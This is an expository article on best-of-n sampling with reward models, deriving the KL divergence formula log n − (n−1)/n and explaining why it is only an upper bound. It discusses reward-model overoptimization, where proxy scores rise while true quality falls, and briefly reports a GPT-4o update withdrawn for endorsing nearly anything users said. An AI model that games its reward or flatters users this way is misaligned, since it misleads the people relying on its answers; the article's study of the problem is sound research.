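# Best-of-n sampling as a bounded and measurable amount of optimization

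## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better responses from a language model without retraining it. The method draws n independent responses to one prompt, scores each with a reward model, and keeps the response with the highest score. A reward model is a network that has learned, from people's choices between pairs of responses, to predict which response people would prefer. Companies use best-of-n sampling to improve answers. Researchers also use it to apply a known amount of optimization to an imperfect score and see how this affects the quality the score is meant to measure. They usually state that amount as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the kept responses differ from the model's ordinary output.

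*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes an example short enough to read in full. A model with 1.2 billion parameters answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model with 12 million parameters selected the winning answer at each n.

| n | Answer kept | Score from the small reward model | Score from a much larger reward model |
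|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about whether mussels and clams stay moist | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A guess that a pipe is having trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A claim that things full of holes are for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |

Each row shows the winner among n draws. But if these four answers were in a single batch, best-of-4 would keep the last one, which is barely an answer, and the sponge answer would rank second.

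A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model that supplies the n draws, before any optimization. "Best-of-n" refers both to the procedure and to the distribution of the responses it selects over repeated runs on the same prompt. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) denotes this distribution by π⁽ⁿ⁾. When n = 1, it is the same as the reference policy.

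Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires n generations for every answer. Some researchers call the method reranking or rejection sampling. The second name can be confusing because Nathan Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and many others use "rejection sampling" for a training method that starts the same way and then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

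### Proxy reward and gold reward

The scores in the table look like measurements of quality, and it helps to know what they are made of. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a network to output a number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y, by minimizing

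$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers either summary; a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues shift their scores so that the reference policy averages zero. Best-of-n needs even less than the differences. It uses only the order of the scores, and as Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out, multiplying every score by a positive constant changes nothing about which response wins.

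A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons will learn to reward some of the wrong things. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained, for example, was biased toward length. They had people make small edits that improved summaries, and checked whether the model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time.

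The score under optimization is therefore a *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. Ideally that would be human judgment, but measuring how true quality changes over a wide range of n takes a great many judgments, which are expensive to collect. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labeled comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the large model to score the answers. The last column of the table shows these gold scores, which are the truth only by stipulation. At n = 30,000, the same riddle yielded an answer about potholes that received a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what human labelers choose and what people want.

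In the riddle, the proxy reward rises between n = 10 and n = 30 while the gold reward falls. *Overoptimization* occurs when further optimization has this effect on average over many prompts. One riddle is weak evidence of it, because gold scores for single prompts fluctuate, and this one recovers at larger n. Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, which in Keith Hoskin's popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

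In *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on fresh prompts, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. Lambert's example from deployment is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model was endorsing nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the offline benchmark results had looked good.

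Average reward is one way to report the result of optimization. The *win rate* is another: the probability that a response from the new policy beats a response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half,

$$P\big(r(y) > r(y')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(y) = r(y')\big), \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Any policy has a win rate of one half against itself. The reward r in the formula can be either the proxy or the gold reward. Suppose a reference policy gives each of the four answers in the table a quarter of the time, and a new policy always gives the fourth. Under the proxy reward, the new policy beats three answers and ties with one, for a win rate of 87.5%. Under the gold reward, it beats only the ramble about mussels and again ties with one answer, for a win rate of 37.5%. Sriraman and Block favor win rates over average rewards because people only supply comparisons,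 so it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a new policy π from the reference policy, for a prompt x, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier a response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over responses that the new policy produces, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance, even though people speak of "KL distance". Because the average is over the new policy's own responses, the divergence is large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference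 policy almost never would.

One policy makes the unit concrete. Rank all the responses of the reference policy by reward, and keep only the top fraction q: draw from the reference policy again and again until a response lands in that top fraction, and return it. Every response in the top fraction has become 1/q times as likely as before, and every other response has probability zero. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the same for everything the new policy can produce, and so is the average:

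$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \tfrac{1}{q} = -\log q.$$

Keeping only the top half of responses gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original distribution. Keeping the top tenth gives 2.3 nats, the top 1% gives 4.6, and the top 0.1% gives 6.9. Each further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 nats. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to keeping only the best one response in 22,000.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring how strongly a process had optimized by taking the negative logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that were at least as good as the one it reached. This measure is much like the KL divergence, but it applies to a single outcome rather than a whole policy. An agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution of actions is called a q-quantilizer, a term the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* takes from Jessica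 Taylor's work on limited optimization.

Best-of-n is similar but not identical to the top-fraction policy with q = 1/n. Most papers give its divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is a little less than log n. For a model that has been trained further, one can estimate the divergence directly by sampling responses from it, summing their token log-probabilities under the new model and the old one, subtracting the old total from the new, and averaging the differences. A formula is useful for best-of-n because this estimate is harder to make when no network outputs the probability that a particular response would win a batch of n.

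### Why researchers read divergence as optimization strength

In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao write that the KL divergence measures "how much optimization we have done". The argument for this measure depends on where the reward model is reliable. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of responses written by an existing model, so its scores can be trusted mostly on similar responses. Sriraman and Block reflect this in their theory by assuming that the proxy reward agrees with the true reward on most pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, which still allows large errors on rare responses.

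Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. A check of ordinary samples would rarely find it. If we keep only the top-scoring half of responses, the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.69 nats and 0.2% of the output has the flaw. At the top 1%, or 4.6 nats, the share is 10%. At the top 0.1%, or 6.9 nats, every response has the flaw. The reward model is the same in each case, but the policy moves further from the region where anyone had checked the scores. Gao and colleagues describe a milder example with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

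A second reason to watch the divergence, given by Beirami and colleagues, is that a policy close to the reference policy will have kept most of its abilities. The choice of KL as the unit was also partly a matter of convention. In the comments under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the LessWrong post that presented the paper by Gao and colleagues, a reader asked "why KL?" and was told that the researchers had mostly followed earlier work on reinforcement learning.

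The argument has a gap, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. In the top-fraction example, the divergence is −log q for any subset that makes up a fraction q of the responses, however it is chosen. If half of the responses have an even number of words, keeping only those gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, the same as keeping the better half. This is a minor worry for best-of-n, which selects only on proxy reward, but other methods can also change the policy in ways unrelated to that reward.

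The main alternative is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which pursues the same proxy reward by changing the model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring ones more likely before the model writes the next batch. This loop has no equivalent of n, and the policy can keep moving for as long as training runs. Many developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, making the reward r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where a larger β holds the model closer to the reference policy. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep it near the responses on which the reward model was trained. The penalty is optional. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in nearly all their experiments, and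 Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, reports that recent recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it. Lambert links its shrinking role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to overoptimize than a reward model's scores.

An experimenter who reports "best-of-64" and one who reports "PPO at 10 nats" may not be measuring the same thing. The experimenter chooses n, but the divergence defined above also depends on the reference policy and the reward, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula gives only an upper bound on it. A nat may also represent a different amount of optimization under each method. Hilton and Gao warned in their post that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

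## The formula log n − (n−1)/n and where it comes from

An experimenter can calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n before sampling any responses. The formula is exact if no single response has positive probability under the reference policy, as in a continuous distribution, and no two responses earn the same reward. Language models produce discrete text, so they don't quite meet the first condition, and the formula is then an upper bound. Under both conditions, the derivation takes a few lines.

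### The derivation

For a given prompt, we can replace each response with its *reward quantile* u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the reference policy produces. By definition, a tenth of the reference policy's responses have quantiles below 0.1 and half have quantiles below 0.5, so u is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, whatever the rewards look like. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) bases its analysis on this substitution.

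The response with the highest reward also has the highest quantile. Best-of-n therefore amounts to drawing n uniform random numbers and keeping the largest. The largest is below some value t only if all n numbers are below t, and since the draws are independent, this has probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winning quantile:

$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

Under the reference policy the density of u is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio of a response at quantile u. Counting gives the same expression. A response can appear in any of the n places in the batch, and it is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, selection makes the median response half as likely as before, a response at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and the very best responses almost 4 times as likely.

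The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that win:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \,du.$$

The integral on the right is the average logarithm of the winning quantile. Integrating by parts,

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \Big[u^n \log u\Big]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{n-1}\,du = -\frac{1}{n},$$

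and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 2 the formula gives 0.19 nats, which is small because a negative contribution partly cancels a positive one. Three quarters of the winners come from the better half of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-2 makes these responses more likely, so they add 0.32 nats to the average. The other quarter come from the worse half, which happens only when both draws land there. These responses become less likely and subtract 0.13 nats.

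### What the formula does not depend on

The result depends only on n. It doesn't depend on the prompt because the quantiles are uniform for every prompt, so, as Gui and colleagues observe, averaging over a set of prompts gives the same number. It doesn't depend on the model's size or skill either. Best-of-64 is 3.17 nats from the original model whether that model has 1 billion parameters or 175 billion.

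The reward affects best-of-n sampling only through the order in which it ranks responses, so the scale and shape of the score distribution don't change the divergence. Suppose one reward model spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 1, while another produces exponentially distributed scores, mostly low with a long tail of high ones. Best-of-64 raises the average score by 1.7 standard deviations for the first and 3.7 for the second, but the divergence is 3.17 nats for both. An experimenter can therefore calculate the divergence in advance, but can't determine from it alone how much reward the optimization has gained.

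Nor does the formula depend on whether the reward model is any good. If every response had a random number permanently attached to it as its score, best-of-64 would still end up 3.17 nats from the reference policy, with responses that were on average no better than before. (The numbers do have to be permanent. If the scorer made up a new random number for every draw, the winner would just be a random member of the batch, and the divergence would be zero.)

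Experimenters often sample at a reduced temperature, which makes a model favor its most likely words. The formula then gives the divergence from that low-temperature distribution, not from the model's distribution at its ordinary temperature.

Statisticians knew the general result well before anyone applied it to language models. They call the best of n responses an *order statistic*, meaning a draw identified by its rank. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004), in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, showed that the KL divergence between an order statistic of any rank and the distribution behind the data is "distribution free" and can be computed from uniform samples. Salmasi and Yari (2015), in *Information Properties of Generalized Order Statistics and Renyie Information*, extended this result to a wider class and noted that the median is the order statistic closest to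 the original distribution. For three draws, keeping the middle response gives a divergence of 0.13 nats, while keeping the best gives 0.43. Keeping the worst also gives 0.43, because reversing the ranking doesn't change the calculation.

### What each additional nat costs

The table compares the divergence of best-of-n at several values of n with that of a policy that keeps only the top 1/n of responses. The last column gives the top fraction a policy would have to keep to match the divergence of best-of-n.

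| n | Best-of-n (nats) | Keeping the top 1/n (nats) | Top fraction that matches best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.0045% |

In the riddle about the thing full of holes, "A sponge" won at n = 10, where the formula gives 1.4 nats. A worse answer replaced it at n = 30, or 2.4 nats, so an increase of one nat took three times as many draws.

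Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats. The step from one draw to two adds 0.19, the step from two to four adds 0.44, and by the step from 64 to 128 the gain has nearly reached its limit of 0.69. The number of responses to generate and score doubles every time. Turned around, the formula says that for large n a divergence of D nats takes about e^(D+1) draws:

- 5 nats takes about 400 draws.
- 10 nats takes about 60,000.
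- 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion.

The figure of 60,000 comes from the 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao. On tasks such as summarization, they could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall, and they calculated how many draws best-of-n would need to get equally far. The summaries in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues were under 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so 60,000 draws could mean generating nearly 3 million tokens to keep one summary. Hilton and Gao concluded that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimization.

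Even a small amount of optimization can be useful. OpenAI found that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for answers from WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. For n = 4, the formula gives a divergence of only 0.64 nats.

### Why best-of-n falls short of log n

In the OpenAI post, Hilton and Gao call log n a naive but "roughly correct" guess for the divergence of best-of-n. Log n is the divergence from keeping only the top 1/n of outputs. The true value for best-of-n is lower by (n−1)/n, which is half a nat at n = 2 and approaches one nat as n grows.

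The two policies can be put in the same form. Gui and colleagues prove that if a policy reweights each response by a non-decreasing function f of its quantile, scaled so that f averages 1, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 f(u)\log f(u)\,du.$$

For the top-1/n policy, f equals n above the cut and zero below it, so the integral is log n. For best-of-n, f is the smooth curve n·uⁿ⁻¹, which approaches n only as u approaches 1.

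For n = 100, the top-1% policy makes every response it can return 100 times as likely as before. Under best-of-100, a response exactly at the 99th percentile becomes only 37 times as likely, and one at the 95th percentile becomes 0.62 times as likely. Best-of-n still returns a response from below the top 1/n when none of the n draws lands there. The probability of this is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for n = 2 and close to 37% for large n.

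The shortfall approaches one nat because the winner's distance from the top, 1 − u, averages about 1/n. Near the top, uⁿ⁻¹ is close to e^(−n(1−u)), so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about log n − n(1−u). The subtracted term, n(1−u), therefore averages about 1.

The subtracted term, (n−1)/n, makes the largest proportional difference when n is small. Best-of-2 has little more than a quarter of the divergence of keeping the top half, while best-of-60,000 has 91% of the divergence of keeping the top one in 60,000. For large n, the term is close to one nat, so best-of-n has about the same divergence as keeping the top e/n of responses, or about 2.7/n. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to both best-of-60,000 and keeping the top one in 22,000.

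For the same average number of draws, the top-fraction policy reaches about one nat more than best-of-n. If it accepts only responses in the top 1/n, it needs n draws on average to find one, and it reaches log n nats. But it requires knowing the score that marks the top 1/n for every prompt, and an unlucky run can take several times n draws. Best-of-n needs no threshold and always stops after n draws.

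### From a footnote to the horizontal axis

The earliest use of the formula that Beirami and colleagues cite is in a footnote to Appendix G.3 of the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues. In that appendix, the researchers tested automatic measures of summary quality by optimizing against each one and seeing whether people liked the results. They compared three of their reward models with ROUGE, an older score based on how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, and ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048 on samples from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model.

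ROUGE and the reward models use different scales, but this doesn't matter here because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. At n = 2,048 the formula gives 6.6 nats whichever of the four scores is used to select, so comparing the scores at equal n also compares them at equal divergence. The footnote is attached to a remark about how far policies trained with PPO had moved from the supervised model. It gives the formula log n − (n−1)/n as a way to calculate the divergence of best-of-n "analytically", without a derivation or any conditions under which it holds.

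Hilton and Gao brought the formula to a wider audience in a 2022 OpenAI post. They present it as exact as long as the distribution has "no point masses", meaning no single outcome has positive probability. They also give a method for estimating the average true reward at each n, which makes it possible to plot the true reward against the amount of optimization, and they drew this plot for the 175-billion-parameter version of WebGPT. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues based their study of overoptimization on the same kind of plot, using the formula to compute the amount of optimization for every best-of-n point from n.

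Beirami and colleagues name six works that state the formula as an equality, including the 2020 footnote and the 2022 post. They describe the formula as the common way to show how reward trades off against divergence for best-of-n. Gui and colleagues prove it in 2024 and credit the post, not the footnote.

Papers have treated the condition less consistently. Statistics papers ordinarily state it up front. *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* (2020), for example, explicitly limits its distribution-free result on how strongly the ranked draws depend on one another to distributions with an invertible cumulative distribution function, which rules out point masses. A language model never strictly meets the condition, but it can come close. Roughly, every response has to be improbable enough that the same one seldom appears twice in a batch of n. Beirami and colleagues point out that Hilton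 and Gao's derivation leaves this assumption implicit. More recent theory tends to be careful about it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same expression in a proof about the gap between best-of-n and the ideal KL-constrained policy, but as an upper bound instead of the equality in the earlier papers.

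## Why the formula is an upper bound and not the exact divergence

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the reward model scores "yes" higher. Best-of-n returns "no" only when all n draws are "no", which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of "yes" rises from 1/2 toward 1, so it at most doubles. The divergence from the reference policy therefore can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many responses we draw, while the formula log n − (n−1)/n grows without limit.

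Beirami and colleagues used this example, in the form of a fair coin, to disprove the claim that the formula gives the exact divergence. They first posted their paper in January 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. For the coin, the exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

The function h is the binary entropy, which is log 2 when two outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The exact divergence is 0.69 nats at both n = 16 and n = 1,000, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

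The formula can overestimate the true divergence but never underestimates it. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every prompt and every n. The bound therefore also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

### The exact probability of each response

Take a model with a finite number of possible responses, no two of which earn the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of a batch scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the winner scores lower than y leaves the probability of y itself:

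$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Beirami and colleagues use an example with three responses, which the reference policy samples with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these probabilities as follows.

| Response | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 1.08 |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 3.44 |

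Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over the best-of-4 output gives a divergence of 0.45 nats. The formula gives 0.64.

### Why the divergence can only be lower

We can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each response in order of increasing reward, with each slice as wide as the response's probability under the reference policy. In the example, the worst response occupies the slice from 0 to 0.3, the middle one 0.3 to 0.9, and the best one 0.9 to 1. Drawing a response from the reference policy is then the same as picking a point uniformly at random and taking the response whose slice contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and takes the response whose slice contains the largest.

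The largest point has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ from the derivation of the formula, and its divergence from a uniform point is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. But a reader sees only the response, which identifies the slice the point fell in but not its position within the slice. Two distributions can't become easier to tell apart when we put both through the same process (a standard theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality). Discarding the position is such a process, so the divergence between the distributions of responses is at most the divergence between the distributions of points.

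In the coin example with n = 2, the likelihood ratio at a point u is 2u. It rises from 0 to 1 across the lower half of the interval ("no") and from 1 to 2 across the upper half ("yes"). Each response has only the average ratio over its half, 0.5 for "no" and 1.5 for "yes". Because x log x is convex, replacing a varying ratio with its average always lowers the divergence, in this case from 0.19 nats to 0.13.

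Beirami and colleagues prove their theorem by making this comparison in each slice, and they also derive the exact gap between the formula and the true divergence. For each slice, they take the KL divergence between the distribution of the winning point's position within the slice and a uniform distribution, then weight it by the probability that the winning point falls in that slice. The gap is the sum of these terms. A very narrow slice adds almost nothing to it because n·uⁿ⁻¹ hardly changes across the slice.

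The data-processing argument comes from Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. Mroueh starts from exponentially distributed random numbers instead of uniform ones, which makes no difference because only their order matters. The proof first maps the random number to a reward, then maps the reward to a response, choosing randomly if several responses share that reward. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. The argument extends the bound to infinite sets of responses and to rewards with ties. Under the two conditions given with the derivation of the formula, neither step loses information, so the formula is exact.

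The bound also extends to blockwise best-of-n, in which the model writes n versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. If a response always has six blocks and n is 4, the bound is 3.8 nats. With a single selection among whole responses, the formula reaches 3.8 nats at about 120 draws. The blockwise bound may well be looser in practice, since a model is much more likely to repeat a short block than a whole response.

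### Repeated responses and tied rewards

The coin's divergence levels off at 0.69 nats because the model can produce only two responses. A model that writes a different essay every time would have the same limit if the grader gave only a pass or a fail and half the essays passed. The formula therefore overestimates the divergence both when responses repeat and when rewards tie, and each case needs a different check.

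Repeats matter when the model has a few likely answers. Once a batch contains the best of them, further draws often produce another copy, which doesn't change the output. Ties matter when the reward gives different responses the same score, even if no response appears twice.

To see the effect of ties alone, suppose that a fraction p of the reference policy's responses pass, and that best-of-n chooses at random among the responses with the highest score. The output passes unless all n draws fail, so its pass rate is

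$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Random choice leaves the relative odds of any two passing responses unchanged, and the same is true of any two failing ones. Every passing response therefore has the likelihood ratio P/p, and every failing response has the ratio (1−p)ⁿ/(1−p), or (1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithms gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = P\log\frac{P}{p} + (1-p)^n\,(n-1)\log(1-p).$$

As n grows, P approaches 1 and the second term vanishes. The divergence levels off at log(1/p), which is also the divergence of a policy that draws repeatedly until a response passes. With p = 0.5, the expression is the same as the one for the coin.

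| n | Formula (nats) | Half of responses pass | 1% of responses pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.69 | 3.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| Limit | None | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The gap in the last column is large at both small and large n. At n = 16, 85% of batches contain no passing response, and best-of-16 then returns a random failure. The formula's 1.84 nats include the effect of choosing the best failure, but a pass/fail grader can't rank failures. By n = 256, most batches contain a pass and the gap has narrowed to 0.56 nats. At n = 1,000 it is wider again because a typical batch has about ten passing responses, which the grader can't rank either.

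The divergence also depends on how ties are broken. Keeping the earliest passing response is equivalent to choosing one at random, since the order of independent draws carries no information. But keeping the shortest passing response ranks the responses further, so the divergence can exceed log(1/p).

Beirami and colleagues assume that every response has a different reward, and they call their assumptions "fairly non-restrictive". Mroueh considers this assumption strong and rarely met in practice. Whether it holds depends on the scorer. A reward model that outputs a number with many decimal places will seldom give two different responses the same score, but a program that checks a final answer or a judge that grades from 1 to 10 will do so constantly. The 2022 OpenAI post requires that the distribution have no point masses, which rules out drawing the same response twice but still allows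 different responses to tie. A model with a continuous range of outputs and a pass/fail reward would meet this condition, yet its divergence would never exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability that a response passes.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) corrects the formula for ties in a fixed pool of items. The divergence then can't exceed log(m/n_top), where m is the number of items and n_top is the number that share the highest score. This is the log(1/p) limit again, with p = n_top/m. With real ratings, the limit can be very low. In one of the paper's examples, which uses one person's ratings of summaries as the proxy reward, no amount of reweighting toward higher ratings gets further than about 0.15 nats from the original pool. That corresponds to 86% of the summaries sharing the top rating.

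Ties are likely to be the main problem for models that solve mathematics problems. Their solutions are long, so two draws are rarely identical, but the checker often scores only whether the final answer is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that collects correct solutions with such a checker. It shows that if a model solves a problem only once in N attempts, a new policy that solves it with probability η must have a divergence of at least roughly η log N − h(η). This lower bound grows with log N because a larger N means a harder problem. For a single problem of fixed difficulty, drawing more solutions raises the divergence of best-of-n toward log(1/p) but never above it.

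Once every output passes, a pass/fail reward can't increase any further, so the ceiling doesn't mean that best-of-n has failed to reach a better policy. Many policies pass every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, among policies with equal pass rates, an objective with a KL penalty favors the one closest to the reference policy. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking approaches the closest policy that always passes, which is the reference policy restricted to its passing responses.

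### How large the gap can be

For distinct rewards, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap from above by

$$2n(n-1)\,e^{-H_2}, \qquad H_2 = -\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^2.$$

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how widely the reference policy spreads its probability. The sum inside the logarithm equals e^(−H₂) and is the probability that two independent draws are the same response. If a model has L equally likely responses, this probability is 1/L.

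A batch of n responses contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch. An experimenter can therefore estimate the bound by counting identical pairs. If about one identical pair turns up per hundred batches, the gap due to repeats is at most about 0.04 nats.

The bound on the gap grows with n², so it quickly becomes loose. If two draws have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the bound is 0.008 nats at n = 64 but 2.0 nats at n = 1,000. The actual gap can stay small at much larger n. Beirami and colleagues computed exact divergences for models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely responses. In each case, the formula was close to the exact divergence while n was far below the number of responses, and the exact divergence levelled off when n was about equal to that number.

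A second result bounds the gap from below. Let ε∞ be the probability that the reference policy gives to the highest-reward response. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns that response, and the divergence approaches log(1/ε∞). The formula is close to log n − 1 by then, so the gap is about

$$\log(n\,\varepsilon_\infty) - 1.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least as fast as log(nε∞), up to terms small compared with log n. This growth begins once n is well above 1/ε∞, the average number of draws needed to see the best response. For the coin at n = 1,000, the approximation gives 5.2 nats, which matches the exact gap.

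Between these extremes, the true curve can rise in steps. In another of the paper's examples, a model has five possible responses. The best has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n almost certainly finds the best of the four common responses but has only a 1% chance of finding the rare one. The divergence is then about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. As n grows and the rare response starts to appear, the divergence climbs again, ending near 9.2 nats. Plotting results against the formula would make the optimization look steady throughout.

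These results about the size of the gap require different responses to have different rewards, but the upper bound on the divergence does not. For example, suppose a trillion equally likely essays are graded pass or fail, and half pass. With n = 16, the chance of drawing the same essay twice is negligible and 2n(n−1)e^(−H₂) is less than a billionth of a nat, but the actual gap is 1.14 nats. Treating all responses with the same score as one response fixes this. It is valid when ties are broken at random, because the relative odds within each group don't change. H₂ then depends on how often two draws receive the same score, and ε∞ becomes the fraction of responses with the top score.

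### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact expression F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is hard to use with a real language model, since nobody can list and score every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the winner's probability under the reference policy, ε, which the model supplies as the product of its token probabilities:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

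The expression comes from giving the top-scoring response a slice of width ε and treating everything below it as continuous. The first term is the contribution of everything below the slice, and the second is that of the slice itself. An experimenter runs best-of-n, puts the winner's probability into d_n, and averages the result over many batches.

The estimator is almost equal to the formula when the winner is so unlikely that nε is far below 1, and it is close to log(1/ε) when nε is far above 1. At n = 20, the formula gives 2.05 nats. The estimator gives nearly the same value for a winner with probability 0.001, 1.91 for probability 0.1, and 0.69 for probability 0.5.

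d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence when ε is ε∞, the probability of the best possible response. But an experimenter doesn't know whether a batch contained that response, and has to use the winner's probability instead. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of the resulting estimates is still an upper bound. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical experiments. They do prove that the estimator always lies between zero and the formula, so using it can't raise the reported divergence above the formula's value. Its main weakness is variance. In the example with one rare, excellent response, the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the batch contains that response.

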